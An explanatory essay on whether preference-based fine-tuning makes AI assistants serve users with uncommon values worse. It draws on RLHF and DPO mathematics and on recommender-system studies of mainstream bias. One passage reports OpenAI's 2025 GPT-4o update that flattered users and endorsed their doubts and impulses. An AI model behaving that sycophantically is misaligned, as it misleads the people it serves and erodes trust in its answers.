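# Do Preference-Trained Assistants Underserve Users with Atypical Values?

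## What does it mean for an assistant to underserve someone?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it so that its answers suit its users. One of the main methods is preference-based fine-tuning, in which people, or AI graders standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they choose. This method combines many people's choices into a single standard of what a good answer is, which some users do not share.

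Suppose Karin and Daniel each have an offer of a better job abroad and ageing parents who want them to stay. Both ask an assistant what to do, in the same words. Answer A treats the move as the user's own decision. It weighs salary and career, explains how to arrange care from a distance, and gives some advice on handling the parents' disappointment. Answer B starts from what a grown child owes to parents and discusses what sort of career could fit around that. Most people, including Karin, prefer A. Daniel prefers B, and next month he would still prefer it for the same reasons. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of conflict as an example in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, where they argue that a statistical consensus can favour individual autonomy and push collectivist norms to the margin.

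Daniel is an atypical user, meaning a person whose choices between answers regularly differ from most other people's for stable reasons rather than through carelessness. If the assistant gives both of them A, Daniel may well still find the part about arranging care useful. But the same model could have written B, and Daniel's shortfall is how much better B would have served him. An assistant underserves atypical users if their shortfall is larger than other people's.

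An assistant underserves someone when it gives them a worse answer than the same model could give. A model that knows too little about a religious tradition to write well from within it has a different fault. Underserving someone is not always wrong. For example, a person with a settled wish for help building a weapon also gets less than they want, and developers have good reason to leave it that way.

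### From comparisons to an assistant

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard sequence, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers to produce the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This model generates two answers to a question $x$, and a person marks one as better. The dataset contains many thousands of these judgements.

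The next step needs an assumption about where the choices come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which every answer $y$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and the chance of choosing one answer over another is a logistic function of the difference in scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad \text{where } d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Equal scores give a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Developers then fit a reward model $r_\phi$, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by minimising

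$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The loss is large wherever the reward model gave a low probability to the choice that somebody actually made.

These formulas use only the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question changes no prediction, so a score of 3 on a question about tax and a score of 3 on a question about grief are not comparable. More important for Daniel, $r$ depends only on the question and the answer, not on who is choosing. His steady preference for B enters the data in the same form as a slip by someone who meant to pick A. (A personalised reward model also takes information about the user as an input.) How far this tilts the result towards the majority depends on conditions that need a separate mathematical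 treatment.

The reward model then supplies the training signal for the assistant $\pi_\theta$. Developers maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the trained model moves away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without the penalty the assistant may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The objective has an exact solution:

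$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a case where the reference model writes A and B equally often and A scores 1 higher. With $\beta = 1$ the trained model gives A about 2.7 times as often as B. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 22,000 to one. A weak penalty can therefore turn a mild lean in the comparisons into near certainty in the answers. The reference model's own probabilities also multiply through: if it wrote B one time in ten and the two answers score the same, B stays at one in ten.

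Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula above to express the reward through the assistant itself, as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Because Bradley–Terry uses only differences, the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the comparisons. It has the same shape as the reward model's loss, but the score $s_\theta$ now comes from the assistant itself:

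$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ measures how much likelier the assistant is than the reference model to write the answer.

DPO training raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, most strongly for pairs that the current model ranks in the wrong order. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual reinforcement-learning method at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods are equivalent only under an assumption that the derivation leaves implicit. The choice between them probably matters little for Daniel, since the DPO loss doesn't take the user as an input either.

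### The place of human comparisons in 2026

The Google DeepMind paper *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) still calls RLHF arguably the most common approach to alignment, but the leading laboratories' own documents describe a mixture of approaches.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written Model Spec, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery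 in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because it had done well on average in a trial with a small number of users.

OpenAI's later documents are less specific. The system card for GPT-5.6 mentions data that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason and follow written policies, with no mention of human comparisons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists conversations from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (subject to opt-outs), synthetic data from earlier GPT models, and material from vendors and experienced professionals. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and comparisons could fall under any of these categories.

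Anthropic is more explicit that people still compare answers. It said it trained Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) with both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, a long document on the values it wants Claude to have, and explained that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, later in 2026, Anthropic says this stage of training aims for behaviour in line with the constitution, and reports that crowd workers still do "preference selection". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google's EU training-data summary (2026) also list human-preference data, alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data.

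None of these documents gives the proportion of the training signal that comes from human comparisons. We can conclude only that Anthropic and Google still use them, and that OpenAI very likely does too. Outsiders cannot estimate the share, but it has probably shrunk as other signals have grown.

The other signals affect Daniel differently. Uncommon values hardly matter when a checker can settle whether an answer is correct, as with a proof or a program. They can matter more when an AI grader ranks answers using written principles. Its rankings can go through the same formulas as human rankings and again produce a single standard, but that standard comes from a document and the grader's own earlier training. Daniel would then be disagreeing with the people at Anthropic who wrote the document as much as with a crowd of annotators. It is not obvious whether this would help Daniel. Anthropic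 wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". That principle could lead a grader to favor helping Daniel on Daniel's own terms, or to prefer A because it stresses personal choice.

### Values, style and group membership

Discussions of preference training tend to group together the many ways a user can differ from most others. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) begins with differences in style, such as whether people prefer a short definition or a long explanation with examples, and formal notation or analogies. Gârbacea later turns to differences in political ideology, attitudes to risk, privacy and moral frameworks, and argues that averaging cannot reconcile these without imposing a value system of its own.

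Style preferences and values need separate treatment because neglecting them does different kinds of harm. Someone who dislikes long answers notices at once and can ask for a shorter one. Daniel may not notice that answer A has already settled a moral question, because the assumption lies in what the answer leaves out. Style is also easier to study, and readers can easily mistake a result about length or tone for one about values. The two sometimes overlap. Gârbacea points out that a liking for answers that admit uncertainty may reflect a commitment to intellectual humility, and a liking for confident ones a different attitude to authority. A workable test is to count a preference as a matter of values if the user would give a moral, religious, political or similar reason for it and would stand by that reason on other questions.

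A person can stand by a value without holding it for life. Tomašev and colleagues stress that values shift with experience and circumstances, and they model how an assistant that relies on an outdated picture of its user could keep that person's values from changing. A passing mood is not a value, so wanting a blunt answer today because of a rush does not make someone an atypical user.

Having atypical values or style preferences is different from belonging to a demographic minority. Gârbacea moves from people with minority preferences to English-speaking, Western and educated annotators within a few sentences. The two are connected, since a pool of annotators that leaves out a country will probably leave out views common there, but the connection is weaker than it looks. Suppose a minority group makes up 10% of a population, and 30% of the group prefer answer B to answer A, compared with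 15% of everyone else. Members of the group are twice as likely to want B, but most of them want A, and 82% of the people who want B are outside the group. Comparing group averages would miss most people like Daniel and count many satisfied people as underserved.

### Three claims that often travel together

The complaint that preference training fails people like Daniel can mean three things:

- **Absolute loss:** atypical users get worse answers than the reference model would have given them.
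- **Unequal gain:** atypical users gain less from preference training than others do, though they may still gain.
- **Sameness:** answers become more alike across users.

An example with invented numbers shows how one of the claims about loss and gain can be true while the other is false. Suppose Karin and Daniel each rate the assistant out of 10, by their own standards, before and after preference training, and the best the model could do for either of them is a 9.

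| Case | Karin, before → after | Daniel, before → after | Karin's shortfall after | Daniel's shortfall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss | 5 → 8 | 5 → 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Unequal gain | 5 → 8 | 5 → 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal gain, lower start | 5 → 8 | 3 → 6 | 1 | 3 |

All three rows are cases of underservice. In the last two, Daniel ends up with exactly the same assistant, so a researcher who tested only the finished product could not tell them apart. But preference training created the gap in one case and left an existing gap unchanged in the other. The researcher would also have to measure the reference model to know whether the preference comparisons caused the gap.

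Sameness measures how similar answers are, not whether anyone is satisfied with them. It can rise while everyone benefits, as when the reference model gave five different dates for a tax deadline and the assistant consistently gives the correct one. It can also stay low while Daniel does badly, because an assistant may vary its wording and examples while always keeping the assumptions behind answer A.

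Much of the literature conflates sameness with failing people who hold minority views. Bao and colleagues, for example, describe models drifting towards a "sanitized consensus that erases minority viewpoints". Their pilot test put 91 synthetic prompts to four models and found that only 13.7% of the 364 responses dealt properly with the conflict, disagreement or ambiguity in the prompt. This measures how models handle hard cases, but nobody with uncommon values rated the answers, so it does not show whether Daniel gets less than Karin.

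Gârbacea describes two possible effects of pooling, which differ in who gets worse answers. In one, 60% of annotators like directness and 40% like careful caveats, and the trained model is direct, so the 40% get a style they like less. In the other, the pooled standard falls between clusters of users, where no one's preferences lie, and the answers "partially satisfy everyone while fully satisfying no one". Karin would then also get answers that don't fully suit her. If they suited her as poorly as Daniel's suit him, the assistant would be mediocre but wouldn't underserve atypical users in particular. Each of the three claims can be tested, but evidence for one does not support the others.

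### Recommender systems as a precedent

The suspicion that pooled choices serve unusual people badly is older than chat assistants. It comes largely from work on recommender systems, the software that picks which films, songs or products to show each person. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar records. If the people who liked the same ten films as Daniel also liked an eleventh, the system suggests it to him. Few people have records similar to those of a person with rare tastes, and researchers have often found that such users get worse recommendations. Tomašev and colleagues point to another concern from this field, feedback loops, in which a system's suggestions shape the choices it later learns from. They regard personal assistants as a different kind of risk, because an assistant generates the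 information and puts it in context.

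## What did recommender systems do to users with unusual tastes?

Researchers have studied two biases in recommender systems that could affect people with unusual tastes. Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to show popular items more often than users' histories warrant. Mainstream bias is its tendency to give better recommendations to users whose tastes resemble the majority's. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021), in *Leave No User Behind*, point out that we can't infer from popularity bias alone how well a system serves different groups of users.

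Popularity bias and mainstream bias can each occur without the other. Someone who mostly watches obscure documentaries may get ten famous films and enjoy them all, which is still popularity bias. A fan of silent comedies may get ten horror films that are as obscure as the films they usually watch but useless to them. Daniel's complaint is closer to mainstream bias, since it concerns whether he gets what he wants. Much of the early evidence, however, was about popularity.

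### The film study and its metric

In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2019), Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues used MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million ratings by 6,040 people of roughly 3,900 films. They called the 20% of films with the most ratings popular, and sorted users by the share of popular films among those they had rated. The fifth of users with the lowest share were the niche users, and more than half of the films they had rated were not popular. The researchers called the fifth with the highest share blockbuster-focused, and popular films made up more than 85% of the films these users had rated, on average.

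The researchers trained each algorithm on 80% of the ratings and had it recommend ten films to each user. Two neighbour-based algorithms were included, one that looks for people with similar ratings and one that looks for films that drew similar ratings from the same people. Two others, biased matrix factorisation and SVD++, describe each user and film by a short list of numbers and predict a rating from how well the two lists match. The researchers tuned these four to about the same precision and added two baselines, one that recommends the most popular films and one that picks at random. Every algorithm except the random one recommended a larger share of popular films than users had in their own records. The increase was largest for niche users, and SVD++ came closest to matching people's histories.

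To put a number on the mismatch, Abdollahpouri and colleagues defined the popularity $\phi(i)$ of a film as the share of all users who have rated it. Group average popularity, $GAP_p(g)$, takes the average popularity of the films in each user's record and then averages over the group $g$. $GAP_r(g)$ does the same for the films the system recommends. The relative change is

$$\Delta GAP(g) = \frac{GAP_r(g) - GAP_p(g)}{GAP_p(g)}$$

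ΔGAP is zero when a group's recommendations are, on average, as popular as what the group already watches. Niche users had the highest ΔGAP under every algorithm, and the researchers concluded that popularity bias is unfair to them.

ΔGAP makes the same recommendations look worse for niche users because it divides by $GAP_p$, the average popularity of the films in a group's records. Suppose that average is 5% for niche users and 20% for blockbuster users, and a system recommends the same ten films to everybody, with an average popularity of 30%. For niche users ΔGAP is $(0.30 - 0.05)/0.05 = 5$, and for blockbuster users it is $(0.30 - 0.20)/0.20 = 0.5$. The niche users' score is ten times as bad for an identical list. In general, if everyone's recommendations have average popularity $c$, then $\Delta GAP = c/GAP_p - 1$, which is always highest for the group with the lowest $GAP_p$. That group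 is bound to be the niche users, because the researchers identified them by how few popular films they watch. Even random recommendations, which don't depend on popularity, gave niche users the highest score.

Giving everyone the same list may still serve niche users worse, just as the same answer suits Karin better than Daniel. The shares of popular films are more informative here than ΔGAP. People who had mostly rated lesser-known films received almost nothing but popular ones. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, again found that recommenders consistently gave niche-focused users popular films and served none of their less common interests. This is good evidence of popularity bias, but it doesn't show whether those users would have liked the films.

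ΔGAP has other weaknesses because it uses averages. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) shows that adding a single very popular item to the data makes the average jump. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, add that an average hides spread. A user who likes both hits and obscure items, but is recommended only moderately popular ones, can score as perfectly served. They propose a newer calibration metric that compares the whole range of popularity instead.

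### Music, anime and books

Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, repeated the film study with data from the music service Last.fm. They chose 3,000 users from more than 120,000: the 1,000 whose listening overlapped least with everyone else's, 1,000 around the median, and the 1,000 with the most overlap. Together they had listened to 352,805 artists, about ninety times the number of films in MovieLens.

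The ΔGAP pattern did not replicate. Kowald and colleagues saw no clear difference between the groups, except with the algorithm that recommends the most popular artists. They also measured how accurately the algorithms predicted each person's listening, which the film study had not done. They scaled listening counts from 0 to 1,000 and took the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual figures.

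| Group | Average-based | User neighbours | User neighbours, adjusted for averages | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-mainstream | 42.99 | 49.81 | 46.63 | 38.52 |
| Medium-mainstream | 33.93 | 42.53 | 37.62 | 30.56 |
| High-mainstream | 40.73 | 46.04 | 43.28 | 37.31 |
| All users | 38.60 | 45.68 | 41.93 | 34.90 |

Low-mainstream listeners had the highest error under all four algorithms. The differences were statistically significant but not large, with error only 3% to 8% above that of high-mainstream listeners. The medium group had the lowest error by a clear margin, and for three of the four algorithms the gap between the medium and high groups was larger than the gap between the high and low groups. If closeness to the majority were all that mattered, the high group should have had the lowest error. Kowald and colleagues suggest that the medium group did well because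 its members had the longest listening records, averaging 715 artists compared with about 500 in the other two groups.

The same group later extended the comparison to films and anime. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) brings together results for Last.fm, MovieLens and the anime site MyAnimeList, each with 3,000 users in three equal groups. On every dataset and under both algorithms, the users with the least interest in popular items had the highest error, 3% to 11% above that of the users with the most interest. With the neighbour method on MovieLens, for example, it was 0.80 points on a five-point scale against 0.72. The middle group fell in between on films and anime, so its lead over the other two seems specific to the music data. An earlier paper in the series, *A Study on Accuracy, Miscalibration,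 and Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2023), reports very similar results using precision and recall, so the gap does not depend on using mean absolute error.

On Last.fm, the listeners least interested in popular music had the lowest ΔGAP (which Kowald calls popularity lift) but got the least accurate predictions. Kowald attributes the ΔGAP result to repeat listening, because the metric gives an artist played a thousand times the same weight as one played once. A researcher who relied on ΔGAP would have identified the wrong group as badly served.

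*The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (Naghiaei, Rahmani and Dehghan, 2022) tested nine algorithms and two baselines on 88,552 ratings of 6,921 books by 6,358 readers. Niche readers had both the highest ΔGAP and the least accurate recommendations, while readers who kept to bestsellers had the most accurate ones. Niche readers also had longer records than bestseller readers, so a shortage of data cannot easily explain their worse results.

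Three studies with nearly the same design disagreed about ΔGAP. To find out why, Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024) reran them in *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation* with different combinations of data, algorithms, user groupings and testing procedures. All four made some difference, but much of the disagreement came from the testing procedure, which includes choices such as which items an algorithm can recommend to each user. The same algorithm trained on the same data showed popularity bias under one procedure and none under another.

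In a newer study, *On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems*, Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2025) ran three algorithms on three real and five synthetic datasets, using three standard software packages. Every algorithm and every dataset showed strong popularity bias in some settings and none in others. The results depended partly on whether popular items also received higher ratings, and on implementation details that papers often leave out. They also depended on the tastes of the most active users, who can become "neighbours" of many people and so influence what those people are recommended. A claim that an algorithm is biased towards popular items therefore means little unless it specifies the exact settings.

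These reversals concern how popular the recommended items were. The accuracy gap has been more consistent, with the least mainstream group receiving the least accurate recommendations for films, music, anime and books.

### How large the accuracy gap can get

Errors of a few per cent hardly sound like a grievance. The gap looks much bigger when researchers ask whether a system puts the right items at the top of its list, which is what users actually see. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, measured this with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). They hid 20% of each user's choices, had the system rank the remaining items and looked at its top 20. An item at position $i$ has $rel_i = 1$ if it is one of the hidden choices and 0 otherwise:

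$$DCG@20 = \sum_{i=1}^{20} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad NDCG@20 = \frac{DCG@20}{\text{best possible } DCG@20}$$

A hit in first place scores 1 point and a hit in third place scores half a point. If a user has two hidden choices and the system ranks them first and third, the user's NDCG is $1.5/1.63 = 0.92$. If the system finds only one and ranks it third, the NDCG is $0.5/1.63 = 0.31$.

Pan and colleagues gave each user a mainstream score, the average overlap between that user's choices and every other user's. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of items two people both chose divided by the number that either chose. They then split users into fifths by that score. The results below are for MultVAE, a widely used neural recommender, with no correction for bias.

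| Fifth of users | MovieLens 1M | Yelp | Amazon CDs and vinyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least mainstream | .2354 | .0686 | .1100 |
| Second | .2764 | .0710 | .1316 |
| Middle | .2986 | .0733 | .1366 |
| Fourth | .3652 | .0901 | .1457 |
| Most mainstream | .4546 | .1355 | .1596 |
| All users | .3260 | .0877 | .1367 |

On MovieLens and Yelp, the most mainstream fifth of users scored nearly twice as high as the least mainstream fifth, and on Amazon's CDs and vinyl they scored 45% higher. On Yelp, the bottom three fifths scored almost the same, and most of the difference is between the top fifth and everyone else. MovieLens also has its largest gap between the top fifth and the next. For these two datasets, it would be about as accurate to say that the system serves very typical users unusually well as to say that it fails unusual ones. Only the Amazon data has its largest gap between the bottom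 fifth and the next.

Pan and colleagues name two causes. One comes from how collaborative filtering works. Data from people with different tastes don't help predict someone's choices and can make the predictions worse. Niche users' data can also worsen predictions for mainstream users, but only mainstream users have enough similar users to outweigh the dissimilar ones. Researchers have long called users without good matches "grey sheep".

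The other cause is that models learn the tastes of niche users more slowly. Pan and colleagues tracked accuracy on held-out data during training and found that it peaked after about 60 epochs (passes through the training data) for the most mainstream group, but nearly 300 for the least mainstream. Developers normally train one model for everyone and judge it by its average accuracy. If they stop early, the model has not finished learning about niche users, but if they continue, it may begin to overfit mainstream users, learning accidental patterns in their records that don't carry over to new choices.

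The learning curves are stronger evidence than the table of underservice in the sense used for assistants. A low NDCG might only mean that a user is hard to predict and that no version of the model would do better. The curves show that the same model serves niche users better after more training, so a developer who stops training when performance peaks for mainstream users gives niche users avoidably worse recommendations. The evidence for the other cause is less direct. It is mainly an argument from the method's design, though Pan and colleagues also found that giving different kinds of users partly separate models helped niche users.

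### Unusual taste or too little data?

A person can get poor recommendations because their taste is unusual or because the system has little data about them. The mainstream score that Pan and colleagues use mixes the two. If one user has chosen 20 films and another has chosen the same 20 plus 180 more, their Jaccard similarity is 20/200, or 0.10, although they disagree about nothing. Two people who have each chosen 200 films and share half of them get 100/300, or 0.33. Users with short records will therefore tend to have low mainstream scores even if their taste is ordinary. The system is also less likely to score well on these users. With 20% of choices hidden, it has 4 films to find for someone with 20 and 40 for someone with 200, and a top-20 list is much more likely to contain some of the 40. Part of the twofold gap on MovieLens probably reflects the length of people's records, and comparing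 users with equally long records would show how much.

The film study's definition instead tends to pick out heavy raters, because there are only so many popular films and anyone who rates hundreds must move on to lesser-known ones. Abdollahpouri and colleagues' niche users had the longest records of the three groups, and some of them may simply be people who watch all kinds of films. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) confirms that niche taste is distinct from scarce data. In three benchmark datasets, users who were both very active and niche in taste were significantly more common than expected.

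Different papers can use "niche" to mean nearly opposite kinds of people. Li (2023), in *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, compared four published definitions of mainstreamness on MovieLens 1M and found that the same person could count as mainstream under one and not under another. Two definitions implied that few users were extreme, and the other two implied that many were. Li also grouped users on four datasets by their similarity to others. Recommendation accuracy overlapped substantially between the groups, so many supposedly unusual users were getting good recommendations.

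Li treated the users whom the model serves badly as the non-mainstream ones. This is sensible for repairing a system, because it directs effort to where service is poor. But researchers can't use it to test whether people with unusual tastes get worse recommendations, since it makes that true by definition.

The book study is the best evidence here that taste matters apart from the amount of data, because niche readers got worse recommendations than bestseller readers despite having longer records. I would put more weight on that comparison than on the much larger gap on MovieLens if the test had been fair to niche readers, but it may not have been.

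### Old records and live users

Nearly all of this research uses offline data. Researchers hide part of a person's record and count a recommendation as a success if it appears in the hidden part. For someone who reads bestsellers, the hidden books are mostly bestsellers, and a system can find many of them by recommending bestsellers to everyone. But recommending an obscure book that a niche reader would have loved but never came across counts as a miss. Some of the accuracy gap may therefore come from this scoring method. The results of Naghiaei and colleagues are consistent with that. Among bestseller readers, algorithms with higher NDCG also tended to have higher ΔGAP (a correlation of 0.79), while among niche readers the two had no meaningful relation.

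The records are also an imperfect guide to taste. People can only choose from what they have come across, and Li and colleagues cite the argument that users may rate popular items because others do, which draws them away from their real interests. A person's tastes could therefore be more unusual than the record suggests, and offline tests would then understate the problem.

Popularity also partly reflects quality. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, reviewed 123 papers and found that most treat a focus on popular items as harmful regardless of the application. They object that some products sell well because they are better or cheaper, and that recommendations can be too obscure to interest users. A niche user who is recommended a famous film may be getting a good film. This weakens the case against popularity bias much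 more than the case against mainstream bias, because a popular film that suits the user should count as good service.

Tests with live users could settle some of this, but Klimashevskaia and colleagues found very few. They describe one large field test at a North American retailer, where a recommender increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular ones more, so overall sales became less diverse. The test did not measure whether customers with unusual tastes were less happy with what they bought.

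*Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of research on matching recommendations to people's past choices, describes a much smaller study that did ask users. In this online experiment by Lesota and colleagues, 56 participants noticed differences between music algorithms in how far the popularity of the recommendations departed from their own habits. An earlier study of perceived popularity bias had reached a different result. The participants may also have noticed a mismatch without minding it, and the sample is too small to conclude much about people with the rarest tastes.

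## How closely does training an assistant resemble training a recommender?

Recommenders and assistants both learn from many people's choices, and developers of both tend to judge the result by an average. The recommender evidence applies to Daniel only to the extent that the two kinds of training are similar. The parts of each correspond roughly as follows.

| Recommender | Assistant | Where the match is loose |
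|---|---|---|
| An item, such as a film | An answer to a question | Everyone chooses from the same catalogue, but an assistant writes each answer afresh. |
| An item's popularity | Majority support for a kind of answer | Popularity depends on how many people came across the item. Support is the share who pick the answer when they see it next to another. |
| A rating, click or purchase | A comparison of two answers | A recommender uses the identity of the person who chose. A standard reward model does not. |
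| A user's record | The question and the conversation so far | A record shows what someone chose before. A question shows what they want now. |
| A list of ten items | One answer | A list has room for one unusual item among nine hits. |

In one respect, comparisons are better data than ratings. A film that few people have come across gets few ratings, however good it is. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), calls this exposure bias. It also describes selection bias: people choose what to rate, and mostly choose things they like or feel strongly about. A rater who compares answers judges whichever pair comes up, so a kind of answer that few people have seen gets the same consideration as a familiar one once it is in a pair. Bias can still come from who the raters are and which answers get into the pairs.

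### Whose choices count

A recommender learns from its own users' ratings, so someone with rare tastes at least contributes to the data. Assistants mostly learn from hired raters or AI graders, and there may be only a few of them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares several public datasets. Anthropic's older dataset has about 169,000 comparisons by 115 people, 28 of whom made most of the comparisons. In another dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made all the choices.

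How well training serves a user therefore depends on their support rate, meaning how common their pattern of preferences is in the training data. Suppose 30% of users share Daniel's preference for B, but only 5% of raters do. Training then treats Daniel as unusual, even though he isn't unusual among users. Conversely, a view that is rare among users but common among raters will do well. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) object more generally that expert annotators who follow a developer's guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users.

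Quality control can lower the support rate further. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says every developer must decide whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers, and notes that technical reports often don't explain such choices. This matters because annotators often disagree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a 63% agreement rate among Anthropic's annotators, where coin flips would give 50%, and describes another project that relied on a "super group" of raters who agreed closely with experts.

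A filter proposed by Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, shows how careful dissent can pass for carelessness. They want to use the choices that ChatGPT users make when it shows them two answers, and to discard those of users who click at random. Their method takes the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If people in general prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ (between 0 and 1) picks it with probability

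$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

With $\mu = 0.7$, a user who picks the stronger model 70% of the time looks fully attentive, and one who picks it half the time appears to be choosing at random. But a user who thinks carefully and disagrees with the majority could also pick it half the time. Daniel probably won't be mistaken for someone choosing at random if most of his questions are about spreadsheets and recipes. The risk is higher for a user whose religion bears on much of what they ask.

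Other checks avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested their own annotators with sets of answers in which only one addressed the request and the others were about unrelated topics, such as a cruise or a recipe. People fail that test through inattention, whatever their values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators whose answers were inconsistent. That check should not exclude Daniel, since he would make the same choices next month. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. They also argue that people often have no settled opinion on the value questions that matter most for alignment, so some apparent minority preferences in the data may not be anyone's real preferences.

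Raters' judgments may also not be fully independent. Raters are typically paid workers in a managed production system, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias many of their ratings in the same direction. A reward model could then learn an effect of those conditions as if it were a widely held preference.

### What raters get to see

Even a representative group of raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, and language models usually write those answers. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared how much people and models vary.

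The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four short answers to each. All four came from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight Meta model. One was the model's default answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between.

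Most of the sets used one of two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, including religion, authority and parent-child ties, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity. Daniel's answer B would fall towards the traditional end. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores on each scale.

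In every country, people were spread widely around the middle, with many in each of the four corners. The five countries looked much alike, so knowing someone's country would hardly help predict which answers they want. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. In English, nearly all the models fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. They spread out a little more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. Sampling with more randomness did not reliably widen the range of values in the answers.

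Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers match only 41% of human preferences. The survey is strong evidence that people vary more than those models did, but it doesn't show that the other 59% of people were badly served. The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both scales, and it excludes every case in which a person picked Llama's default answer. People picked that answer, out of four, 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, so many people whose scores fall outside the models' range may have been content with an ordinary answer. The respondents were also judging requests that were not their own, and the models dated from early 2025 or before, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

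The narrow range has a more direct consequence for training. Suppose an answer's score depends on how far it draws on religious faith, $v(y)$, and how clear it is, $c(y)$, with weights $a$ and $b$. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers:

$$a\,\big[v(y_1) - v(y_2)\big] + b\,\big[c(y_1) - c(y_2)\big]$$

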